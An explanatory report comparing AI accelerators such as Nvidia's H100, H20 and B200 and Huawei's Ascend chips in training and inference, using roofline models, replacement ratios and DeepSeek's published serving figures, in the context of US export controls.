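# How far weaker, older or memory-rich chips can replace frontier accelerators in AI training and in inference

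## What do training and inference ask of a chip?

An AI accelerator is a chip for matrix arithmetic, which makes up nearly all the work of a large language model. Developers use accelerators for both training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. The first and usually largest part of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data to predict text. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to produce output. The same Nvidia chips often do both jobs, but training and inference strain different parts of the hardware, so a chip that is weak for pretraining may still work well for serving.

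Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China. If Chinese developers fall back on weaker chips, and those chips are better suited to running models than to training them, the restrictions should slow the development of new models more than the use of existing ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek seems to be an example. It has said that the model it released in April 2026 can use chips from China's Huawei for inference. *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, a New York Times report carried by The Business Times in May 2026, cites two unnamed people in the semiconductor industry who said DeepSeek had still trained the model on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did not respond to the reporters, so the claim about training rests on those two people.

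### Four properties of a chip

Engineers measure arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractions) a chip can do per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is the usual basis for comparison, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Real jobs fall short of the peak. In tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, the H100 reached 700 to 750 trillion FLOP/s on large matrix multiplications.

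Memory capacity is the amount of data that fits in the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, 80 GB on a standard H100. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between those stacks and the processor, 3.3 terabytes a second on the same chip. Nvidia's H200 gives some idea of the effect of memory alone, because it has the same processor die as the H100 but six stacks of newer memory instead of five. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, credits the memory for the H200's better performance at inference.

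Interconnect means the links between chips. Links inside a server or rack (scale-up) are much faster than links between racks (scale-out). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers in which each Nvidia B200 can send 900 GB a second to the other chips in its server. The eight chips in each server share 400 GB a second for traffic to other servers, or 50 GB each, which is an eighteenth of the speed within the server.

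Whether a job needs a faster processor or faster memory depends largely on how much arithmetic it does with each byte it fetches from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes this with a standard formula, the roofline model. If P is the peak FLOP/s, B the memory bandwidth and I the number of operations per byte fetched, then the speed of the job cannot exceed the smaller of P and B × I. The two limits are equal when I is P / B, which is about 300 operations per byte for the H100. A faster processor doesn't speed up a job below that ratio, because the processor is already waiting for data, and faster memory doesn't speed up a job above it.

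### One step of pretraining

Meta's Llama 3 70B is a convenient example. It has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining repeats the same step many times, and each step usually processes one to ten million tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

The step begins with the forward pass, in which text goes through the model's layers and the model predicts the next token at every position. Because the chips process thousands of tokens together, they use each weight in thousands of multiplications every time they read it from memory. This is far more than 300 operations per byte, so FLOP/s limits the speed. The chips also need enough memory capacity to keep the intermediate results of every layer for the next phase. In the training of GPT-3, these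 results took up more than five times as much memory as the parameters.

In the backward pass, the chips compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction error. This takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and FLOP/s limits it in the same way.

Then the chips have to exchange gradients. To finish in a reasonable time, a developer runs many copies of the model at once on different text, and all the copies must start the next step with the same weights. So they pool their gradients in an operation called AllReduce. There is one gradient for every parameter, which for the 70-billion-parameter model means another 140 GB at two bytes each, and interconnect is the limit on this step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of a batch that takes four seconds to compute and one more to synchronise, so the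 run loses 20% of its time. Engineers can hide part of the exchange by overlapping it with computation, and *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, treats how well they do this as the deciding factor in a cluster's performance. Overlapping cannot hide the delay from a straggler, since one slow server stalls the whole job, as *From Detection to Recovery* points out.

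Each training step ends with the weight update, in which each chip adjusts its share of the parameters. The chip reads and rewrites many stored numbers and does little arithmetic on each, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the update runs, though the update happens only once per step.

FLOP/s therefore limits most of the work, but communication matters more as the cluster grows. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), which describes training a model of similar size on up to 4,096 GPUs, ranks communication above peak arithmetic as the limit at large scale. Memory capacity also sets a minimum number of chips. Avesani and colleagues estimate that gradients, intermediate results and the optimiser's records bring the memory needed for training to between four and ten times the size of the model. For Llama 3 70B that is 560 GB to 1.4 TB, so holding one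 copy in training takes 7 to 18 H100s.

### One inference request

To answer a question, Meta's finished model needs its 140 GB of weights in memory. They fit on two H100s, with 20 GB to spare.

The first phase is prefill, when the chips process the whole prompt in parallel. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens it to training, and FLOP/s is usually the limit here too. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token prompt needs 140 trillion operations on a 70-billion-parameter model. Two H100s at their peak would do that in about 0.07 seconds.

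Prefill produces the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far, so the chips don't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text, so memory capacity limits how much text the chips can handle. Patel and Singh put the cache for Llama 3 70B at 1.3 GB with 4,000 tokens of text and 43 GB with 128,000. Some older designs need much more memory. GPT-3 would need 618 GB at the longer length, more than its weights take up, if it could handle a text that long.

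Decode is the phase in which the model writes its answer, one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips must read all the weights and the whole cache from memory to produce each one. Reading 140 GB at the combined 6.6 terabytes a second of two H100s takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that token would take about 0.07 milliseconds. For a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and memory bandwidth alone determines the speed. Writing an answer as long as the 1,000-token prompt takes at least 21 seconds, about 300 times as long as processing the prompt.

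Operators reduce this bottleneck by batching, which means decoding for many users together so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. With a large enough batch, the multiplications by the weights approach the FLOP/s limit again. But each user has a separate cache, so reading the caches remains limited by bandwidth at any batch size, as Patel and Singh note. The caches also take up memory. The 20 GB left over on the two H100s would hold about 15 conversations of 4,000 tokens, far too few to use the arithmetic units fully. Extra memory on a chip therefore helps decode even when the weights already fit, because it allows larger batches.

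A model that spans several chips depends on the interconnect between them. Ma and Patterson observe that messages during decode are small and frequent, so a link's latency matters more than its bandwidth. In training, bandwidth usually matters more.

### A few chips or thousands

Training and inference differ most directly in the amount of work. Training gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That is about 240 years on one chip, or three months on a thousand. For inference, the outside evaluation *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) measured peak memory use of about 80 GB per device, the capacity of one H100.

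A thousand chips in a pretraining run must also work as one machine, because they exchange gradients in every step. Meta runs such jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs spread over several buildings. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) report in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that, compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long between racks, 15 times as long between zones of the same data centre, and 30 times as long between buildings.

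In serving, by contrast, one user's answer does not depend on another's, so an operator who needs more capacity can start another copy of the model, and the copies never have to exchange anything. A popular service may well use as many chips as a pretraining run, but its copies can run in different cities and on different makes of chip, and a slow copy delays only its own users.

Before large language models, Ma and Patterson write, inference in data centres usually ran on a single chip; now a model's weights alone often require several. Mixture-of-experts models need even more, because all their parameters must stay in memory even though each token uses only some of them.

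### Three kinds of substitute

A controlled chip is one that exporters need a licence to send to a given country. A substitute chip is whatever a developer there uses instead, and the substitutes in China are weak in different ways.

Nvidia's H20 has little arithmetic and a lot of memory. The company designed it for the Chinese market to fit under the US limits, and the H200, from the same generation, has over six times its processing power, by the count of McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. Yet IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which argued in 2025 for blocking its export, rates the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. That figure needs some care. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, claimed a lead of over 20% for one of Nvidia's China chips before they had entered mass production, so the number probably began as a calculation from specifications.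 ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* ties the advantage to low batch sizes. That fits the account of decode above, since large batches need the arithmetic that the H20 lacks. (Two earlier export models, the A800 and H800, had a different handicap: nearly the full processor of the A100 and H100, but slower links between chips.)

Older chips are weaker in both arithmetic and memory. The A100, released in 2020, has about a third of the H100's FLOP/s and a little under half of its memory bandwidth, so the gap is larger in arithmetic than in bandwidth.

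Domestic designs are the third kind, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main example. The Ascend 910C's specifications are close to the H100's, with 752 trillion FLOP/s and 3.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth. DeepSeek measured it at about 60% of the H100's performance, which IFP gives as a figure for inference. Software causes some of the trouble with these chips. Blablová and Rahman relay developers' complaints that Huawei's programming tools are unstable and poorly documented. They also report that ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. One would expect this split from the hardware, but the software might be as much the reason for it.

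These differences don't restrict a chip to either training or inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could probably repurpose some specialized inference chips for training without much effort.

### The controls, and two outcomes to compare

US controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the official announcement, is dated 7 October, and the rules on chips took effect on the 21st. The first threshold for chips was about the level of the A100, and the government has changed it several times since.

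People who follow the export controls closely disagree about their purpose. McGuire, who supports them, says the goal is to hinder China's ability "to develop or run AI models at scale". In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out the best argument for selling the H20 without quite endorsing it. That argument works only if the goal is the narrower one of disrupting China's pursuit of frontier capabilities.

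The disagreement is easier to analyze if we separate development from deployment. Development refers to which models a developer can create and when, and deployment refers to how much use of those models it can serve. A control that delays a Chinese model by a year affects development, while one that leaves the model on schedule but forces its developer to ration access affects deployment.

These two outcomes for a developer do not correspond exactly to a chip's two jobs, training and inference. Developers also use inference to produce training data and to carry out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. A chip that performs well only at inference may therefore still help to create the next model.

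## How many weaker chips replace one stronger chip?

The replacement ratio is the number of substitute chips needed to do the work of one stronger chip in a stated job. It depends heavily on the job. Going by specifications, replacing one Nvidia H100 takes nearly seven H20s in pretraining, but in some kinds of decode a single H20 does more than an H100. Both results are easy to check because they follow from the two chips' arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but they are also easy to trust too much because they use peak speeds.

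### Specifications of seven chips

Manufacturers don't all count speed the same way. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet and H200 page both list 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that works only when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Ordinary training and inference use dense matrices, for which the peak is half as high, so SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives 989 trillion. It also gives the chip's link speed as 450 GB a second in each direction, while NVIDIA adds the two directions and advertises 900.

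The H20 figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. For the A100, Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* and arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* give the same arithmetic figures and differ only in how they round the bandwidth.

Huawei's figures have to be combined from more than one source. Tom's Hardware lists the memory and links of the Ascend 910C but not its 16-bit speed. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's chairmen, lists a system of 384 of these chips at up to 300,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 781 trillion per chip, slightly above the 752 trillion given earlier. For the newer Ascend 950DT, the keynote gives speeds only at 8 and 4 bits. Huawei's specifications for an eight-chip server work out to 425 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 96 GB per chip,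 while the highest-specification version of the chip has 547 trillion FLOP/s and 144 GB.

The last chip in the table is the B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists it at 10,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits. The article also lists the H200 at 4,000 trillion, which is its sparse figure, so the B300's figure is probably sparse too. Halving it for dense matrices and again for 16-bit numbers gives about 2,500 trillion. This is an inference, but it fits SemiAnalysis's estimate that a 910C has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip.

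| Chip | Dense 16-bit FLOP/s (trillions) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect, both directions (GB/s) | FLOP per byte at balance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.04 | 600 | 153 | Alpha One Index; arthurchiao.art |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 295 | NVIDIA |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 37 | TweakTown |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 206 | NVIDIA; SemiAnalysis |
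| Ascend 910C | 752–781 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | 235–244 | Tom's Hardware; Xu |
| Ascend 950DT | 425–547 | 96–144 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 106–137 | Xu; Huawei |
| B300 | about 2,500 | 279 | 8.0 | 1,800 | about 310 | Tom's Hardware |

"FLOP per byte at balance" is a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. The processor limits jobs that do more arithmetic than this per byte moved, and memory bandwidth limits the rest. The H20 has by far the lowest value because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed but kept its memory.

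### The H20 against the H100

The roofline model from the previous section gives the top speed of a job. For comparing chips it is handier to write it as a time. A job takes at least as long as the larger of two numbers:

- its operations divided by the chip's FLOP/s
- the bytes it must fetch divided by the chip's memory bandwidth

The rule uses the larger number rather than the sum because a chip can fetch its next data while it calculates. The replacement ratio is the time on the weaker chip divided by the time on the stronger one.

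In pretraining, and usually in prefill, FLOP/s limits both the H20 and the H100. At 16 bits, the H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s and the H20 at 148, so matching one H100 takes about 6.7 H20s. The ratio is the same at 8 bits, because both chips run twice as fast.

In decode, the number of users in the batch determines whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic limits the chip's speed. Suppose a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) has N parameters stored at 16 bits, and b users share each reading of the weights. Ignoring the KV cache for now, the chip fetches 2N bytes and performs 2N × b operations to write one token for every user, which is b operations per byte. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users and the H100 at 295.

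Below 37 users, memory bandwidth limits both chips. The H100 has 3.35 TB/s and the H20 has 4.0 TB/s, a ratio of 0.84, so 84 H20s do the work of 100 H100s. Each H20 is therefore 19% faster than an H100. This is close to the "over 20% faster" claimed in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, which supports the suspicion that the claim came from a calculation.

Between 37 and 295 users, the H20 is limited by arithmetic and the H100 by memory bandwidth. Each additional user therefore adds to the H20's processing time but not the H100's, and the number of H20s needed to match one H100 rises in proportion to the number of users. The two chips perform equally at about 44 users. Above 295 users, arithmetic limits both chips, and it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100, the same as in pretraining.

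Llama 3 70B, the example from the previous section, needs two chips of either kind to hold its weights. With 16 users, two H20s take 17.5 milliseconds to generate one token for every user, and two H100s take 20.9. With 128 users, the H20s take 60.5 milliseconds, 2.9 times as long as the H100s, which still take 20.9. With 512 users, the H20s take 242 milliseconds and the H100s take 36.

Whether the H20 is a good inference chip depends on the batch size. Measurements on other hardware also show the gap between chips widening as users are added. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports a gap of 7% between two cards with 8 users and 64% with 256.

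The number also depends on which stronger chip is being replaced. The H200 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth, so even at small batches, where the H20 outperforms the H100, it takes 1.2 H20s to replace one H200. It takes 2 H20s to match a B300's bandwidth and about 17 to match its arithmetic throughput.

### How the KV cache lowers the ratio

The calculation so far counted only the weights, not each user's separate KV cache. In Llama 3 70B, eight attention heads share each cache entry, so the chip does only about eight operations per byte it reads. That is far below even the H20's balance point, so bandwidth limits this part of the work on both chips at any batch size.

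Within each layer, a chip reads the caches and multiplies by the weights one after the other, so the two times add up. If P is the chip's FLOP/s, B its bandwidth and C the size of one user's cache, the time to write one token for everyone is

max(2N × b / P, 2N / B) + b × C / B

The H20 is slower than the H100 in the first term once the batch is large, but always faster in the second, which matters more as conversations get longer. With the cache sizes from Patel and Singh, 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and roughly 10.5 GB at 32,000, the number of H20s needed to replace one H100 is as follows.

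| Users in the batch | Weights only | 4,000 tokens each | 32,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 128 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 512 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

At 4,000 tokens, no batch can push the ratio above 2.4, because the caches grow along with the batch. At 32,000 tokens the chips are nearly equal, even though one has less than a sixth of the other's arithmetic. (The table assumes enough chips to hold all the caches, about 70 H100s in the most demanding case, and ignores the time they spend communicating.)

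The H20's larger memory also helps a little. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, and one with eight H20s has 768 GB. After loading the model's weights, the H100 server has room for 11 conversations of 128,000 tokens and the H20 server has room for 14. Counting both the larger batch and the faster memory, the ratio falls to 0.8 H20s per H100.

### How DeepSeek's attention can raise it again

The cache has this effect only if it is large, and developers have worked hard to shrink it. DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed version of each token and reduces the cache by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). With less cache to read, the chips spend a larger share of their time on the weights, where the H20 is weak. If Llama 3 70B's cache were 93.3% smaller, the ratio for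 512 users with 4,000 tokens each would rise from 2.4 to about 5.8.

MLA saves memory, but it also takes away part of the advantage of memory-rich chips because it requires more computation for each byte read from the cache. In DeepSeek-V3, each token's cache entry in one layer holds 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes at 16 bits, and all 128 attention heads use the same entry. That requires about 240 operations per byte, against eight for Llama. An H100 can just about keep up, since its balance point is 295 operations per byte. The H20's is 37, so for this part of the work too it would take more than five H20s to match one H100.

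DeepSeek's use of a mixture of experts has the opposite effect. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a V3 layer. If 512 users decode together, the average expert handles only 16 tokens, so the chips do about 16 operations for each byte of expert weights, and bandwidth still limits both the H20 and the H100. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit on the experts only at around 1,200 users. Large operators reach such numbers by pooling requests, and Zuo and colleagues describe DeepSeek decoding on groups of 144 chips. How well the H20 suits a DeepSeek model therefore depends on the size of the service, and the chip might be a better bargain for a small company than for DeepSeek itself.

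### Why age hurts training more

The A100 is two years older than the H100, and its specifications were not reduced for export. Replacing one H100 takes 3.2 A100s when arithmetic is the limit (989 / 312 TFLOP/s) and 1.6 when memory bandwidth is (3.35 / 2.04 TB/s). If decoding only has to read the model's weights from memory, the ratio stays at 1.6 up to 153 simultaneous users, then rises to 3.2 at 295. Both chips have 80 GB of memory, so a model that fits on a given number of H100s also fits on the same number of A100s.

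The difference between 3.2 and 1.6 is typical of how the hardware has developed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, dense 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. At those rates, replacing one new chip takes about 11 five-year-old chips in training, but 2.8 in bandwidth-limited decode. The training figure divided by the decode figure doubles with about every two and a half years of age difference between the chips.

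Arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth partly because Nvidia specialised its chips. It added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and introduced Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices directly, in 2017. Each first-generation Tensor Core performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, and later generations handled larger matrices. None of these changes required faster memory. Bandwidth depends on the memory standard and the width of the connection to the processor, and the move to HBM in 2016 was a one-time jump.

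These rates assume 16-bit numbers on both chips. Newer chips can also calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 does not support. In 8-bit training, the H100's dense peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, while the A100 is still limited to its 16-bit peak of 312 trillion, so the ratio doubles to 6.3. The missing format matters less for decode, because an operator can store the weights in 8 bits to save bandwidth and convert them on the chip before multiplying.

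Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that power per chip doubled only about every 15 years, so a five-year-old chip draws roughly 80% as much as a new one. Eleven of them would use about nine times the power of the chip they replace. For decode, the old chips needed to replace a new one would use a little over twice its power. An operator may be able to accept that increase for decode for years, especially if the chips are already paid for.

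### Huawei's chips on paper

The H20 and the A100 both have much less arithmetic than the H100, which is enough to make them poor at pretraining. The 910C comes closer. It takes about 1.3 of them to match one H100's arithmetic and 1.05 to match its memory bandwidth. Each 910C has 60% more memory than an H100, and its links are 13% slower. Huawei also connects 384 of them in one fast network, whereas Nvidia's H100 and H200 servers connect eight. On specifications alone, the 910C would be a good substitute for the H100 in training or inference.

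DeepSeek measured the chip at 60% of an H100's performance, which implies that about 1.7 of them replace one H100. McGuire points out that the chip has 80% of the H100's processing power on paper, so it performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. The shortfall is larger if DeepSeek tested inference, as IFP reports, because memory bandwidth alone would predict near-parity with the H100 in decode.

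One can express this by adding utilisation, the share of its peak that a chip achieves. When arithmetic is the limit, the ratio is

(FLOP/s of the stronger chip × its utilisation) / (FLOP/s of the weaker chip × its utilisation)

Replacing one H100 takes 1.3 of Huawei's 910C chips if both achieve the same utilisation, and 1.7 if the H100's utilisation is about 1.3 times as high. Epoch AI, in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's plans, expects such a gap in utilisation because Huawei's software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. McGuire adds that Ascend chips are substantially less reliable, which hurts pretraining more than serving. Because the two chips' peak 16-bit performance differs so little, any difficulty developers have in training on the 910C at 16 bits must come mainly from software, reliability and the problems of running very many chips together.

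The only hardware weakness that qualifies this is the 910C's lack of native 8-bit floating point. It takes about 2.5 of these chips training at 16 bits to match one H100 training at 8 bits. For inference, Zuo and colleagues report that 8-bit integers give efficiency comparable to 8-bit floating point, so the gap matters mostly in training.

Huawei's next chips are closer to the H20's design. The 950DT has less 16-bit arithmetic than the 910C and more bandwidth. Matching an H100 takes between 1.8 and 2.3 of them in arithmetic but only 0.84 in bandwidth, which is also the H20's bandwidth figure. Epoch AI attributes this shift to Huawei replacing two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400, probably because its Chinese supplier has trouble making large dies without defects.

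The 950PR combines the same processor as the 950DT with cheaper memory that runs at 1.6 terabytes a second. Xu recommends the PR for prefill and the DT for "decode and training". The arithmetic in training is much more like prefill than decode, but Xu groups training with decode because both need fast memory and fast links. The chips in a training run also have to update weights and exchange gradients, and the simple ratio of FLOP/s does not account for either.

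The number of Huawei 950DTs needed to replace one Nvidia Blackwell chip depends heavily on the measure used. On paper, one B300 equals two 950DTs in bandwidth and roughly five in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the ratio at 6.75 for 4-bit arithmetic. *DeepSeek* (2026), an item on the Serbian news site Naslovi.net, reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that training a model as large as the world's biggest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s (the B300 paired with an Nvidia CPU) or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. His ratio of four is lower than the arithmetic suggests, although weaker software should make it higher, so it is probably a round number. For decode, TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports about 30% of the throughput of a Blackwell GB200, so matching one GB200 would take more than three 950DTs, which is more than bandwidth alone would predict.

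The comparison also depends on price, because a buyer who needs twice as many chips at half the price spends the same amount on them. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the B300's advantage in 4-bit arithmetic shrinks from 6.75 times per chip to about 3.4 times per dollar, and the two chips are equal in bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT has no authoritative price, so either chip could easily turn out to have a modest lead on that last measure.

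### Ratio and elasticity

The replacement ratio can change as a developer replaces more strong chips with weak ones. The marginal replacement ratio is the number of weak chips needed to replace one more strong chip while keeping output the same. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, to measure how much this ratio changes. If a developer has S strong chips and W weak ones, σ is the percentage by which W / S rises when the marginal replacement ratio rises by 1%.

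The standard formula with a constant elasticity, known as the CES production function, is

Y = A × [a × S^ρ + (1 − a) × W^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, such as tokens served or training steps completed per day, A is overall productivity, and a is the weight on strong chips. The formula implies a marginal replacement ratio of

a / (1 − a) × (W / S)^(1/σ)

If ρ is 1, σ is infinite and the second factor disappears. The chips are then perfect substitutes and the marginal ratio stays constant, so if 6.7 weak chips replace the first strong one, another 6.7 replace the last. With a finite σ, the marginal ratio rises as weak chips replace strong ones. To illustrate, if σ were 4, the marginal ratio would double when a developer went from equal numbers of each chip to 16 weak chips for every strong one. As σ approaches zero, the developer needs the two kinds in fixed proportions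 and cannot replace one with the other.

The ratios above assume perfect substitution, meaning that the thousandth H20 adds as much capacity as the first. This is reasonable for serving, as long as one copy of the model fits on a modest group of chips, but much less so for pretraining. Using more chips in a run means more communication between them and more failures, so the replacement ratio should rise with the size of the run. Mixing strong and weak chips in one run wastes further capacity, because the fast chips sit idle until the slow ones finish unless engineers divide the work unevenly.

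The difference matters when people use these numbers to judge the effects of a shortage of strong chips. If the ratio and the elasticity are both high, the shortage is mainly a problem of money and electricity, which a rich developer can solve by buying more weak chips. With a low elasticity, replacing strong chips could become very difficult in the largest runs, even if the ratio is near 1 at small scale. The 910C may be such a case, since its specifications are close to the H100's and most of its reported weaknesses get worse as clusters grow.

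The comparisons by Epoch AI and McGuire are ratios of performance and output, which are not enough to estimate σ. It is unclear whether anyone has published an elasticity for AI accelerators, let alone separate ones for training and inference. Economists would normally estimate these from how buyers change their mix of chips when relative prices change, but Chinese buyers also face licences, smuggling and shortages, so their purchases reflect what they could get more than what they would have chosen. A more direct method would be to run the same training job on clusters of different sizes and mixes and record how the replacement ratio changes, but only a few companies have the hardware to do this.

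## How well do weaker and older chips serve models in practice?

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. It also published two hours of figures from live traffic on that chip and on a rival it did not name. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) calls this the first published comparison of what Chinese and American chips earn in production, and implies that about 2.7 Ascends replace one rival chip. All the production figures are DeepSeek's own, and nobody has independently verified them.

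### DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT

V4.1 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters, according to NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*. DeepSeek ran it on nodes of 128 Ascend chips during an afternoon of peak demand, when requests averaged 98,000 input tokens. ITHome's *国产算力换挡提速*, which follows DeepSeek's announcement closely, reports a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token, then 138 tokens a second per stream. At off-peak prices, each chip brought in 118 yuan (about $17.60) an hour.

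| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rival chip | Ascends per rival chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | – | DeepSeek |
| Output speed per stream | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s | – | DeepSeek |
| Revenue per chip-hour, off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 2.7 | DeepSeek |
| Decode throughput per chip | 42% of the rival's | – | 2.4 | Freedom Bunker |
| Prefill throughput per chip | 26,030 tokens/s | 77,740 tokens/s | 3.0 | TecnoAndroid |

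The prefill figures deserve less trust than the rest, because TecnoAndroid does not say where they come from.

DeepSeek called the other chip only "a certain competing product". People in the industry take it to be Nvidia's B200 or the GB200, which pairs B200 processors with an Nvidia CPU. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that the GitHub page for DeepInfer, DeepSeek's serving software, lists support for Huawei's Ascend 950 and for Nvidia's SM100, which is the Blackwell architecture. The rival is therefore very probably a Blackwell chip, but the list doesn't show which one.

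### Between bandwidth and arithmetic

The Ascend has half of the B200's memory bandwidth, 4 terabytes a second against 8. It is further behind in 8-bit arithmetic, though sources disagree about how far. TMTPost gives it a dense peak of 804 trillion FLOP/s against 4,500 trillion for the B200, a ratio of 5.6. TecnoAndroid puts the Ascend at 1,034 trillion, which would make the ratio 4.4. Both figures may be right, for different versions of the chip. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so the company sorts both into several grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

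The measured decode ratio of 2.4 lies between the bandwidth and arithmetic limits, much closer to the bandwidth limit, as the roofline rule would predict for a moderately large batch. Prefill fits the rule less well. Arithmetic should limit prefill, so one B200 should replace 4.4 to 5.6 Ascends, but the reported ratio is 3.0.

DeepSeek's benchmark charts show an even smaller gap. According to values a TMTPost contributor read off the charts by eye, the B200 was consistently about 2.7 times as fast as the Ascend at prefill. As the number of tokens per chip in one pass rose from 8,192 to 32,768, the Ascend's speed rose from 29,900 to 31,900 tokens a second and the B200's from 79,500 to 87,500. The Ascend therefore used between 1.6 and 2.1 times as large a share of its peak as the B200 did. Epoch AI had expected the opposite because Huawei's software is less mature.

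The TMTPost article's explanation is that the B200 has more arithmetic capacity than DeepSeek's way of running prefill can use. DeepSeek spreads prefill over only two to eight chips because it prioritises short waits and little communication over keeping every arithmetic unit busy. This seems plausible, because faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time spent on communication and memory access, so a faster chip spends a larger share of its time waiting. DeepSeek has also rewritten much of the Ascend's low-level software for its own models, so another developer might not reach the same utilisation.

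### The same number of users, or the same speed?

For decode, the charts compare the two chips at six batch sizes. DeepSeek used the same settings for both: 64 chips sharing the model's experts, 130,000 tokens of context, and a small draft mechanism that predicts three tokens ahead for the main model to check. The first four columns below come from TMTPost's readings and simple division. The fifth shows how fast each user's text appears on the Ascend. The sixth estimates how many Ascends it takes to match a B200 serving its users at the same speed, using linear interpolation between the chart's points.

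| Users per chip | Ascend, tokens/s | B200, tokens/s | Ascends per B200, same users | Speed per user on the Ascend, tokens/s | Ascends per B200, same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 1.1 | 338 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 1.2 | 294 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 1.5 | 213 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 2.1 | 131 | 3.2 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 2.6 | 71 | – |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 2.8 | 39 | – |

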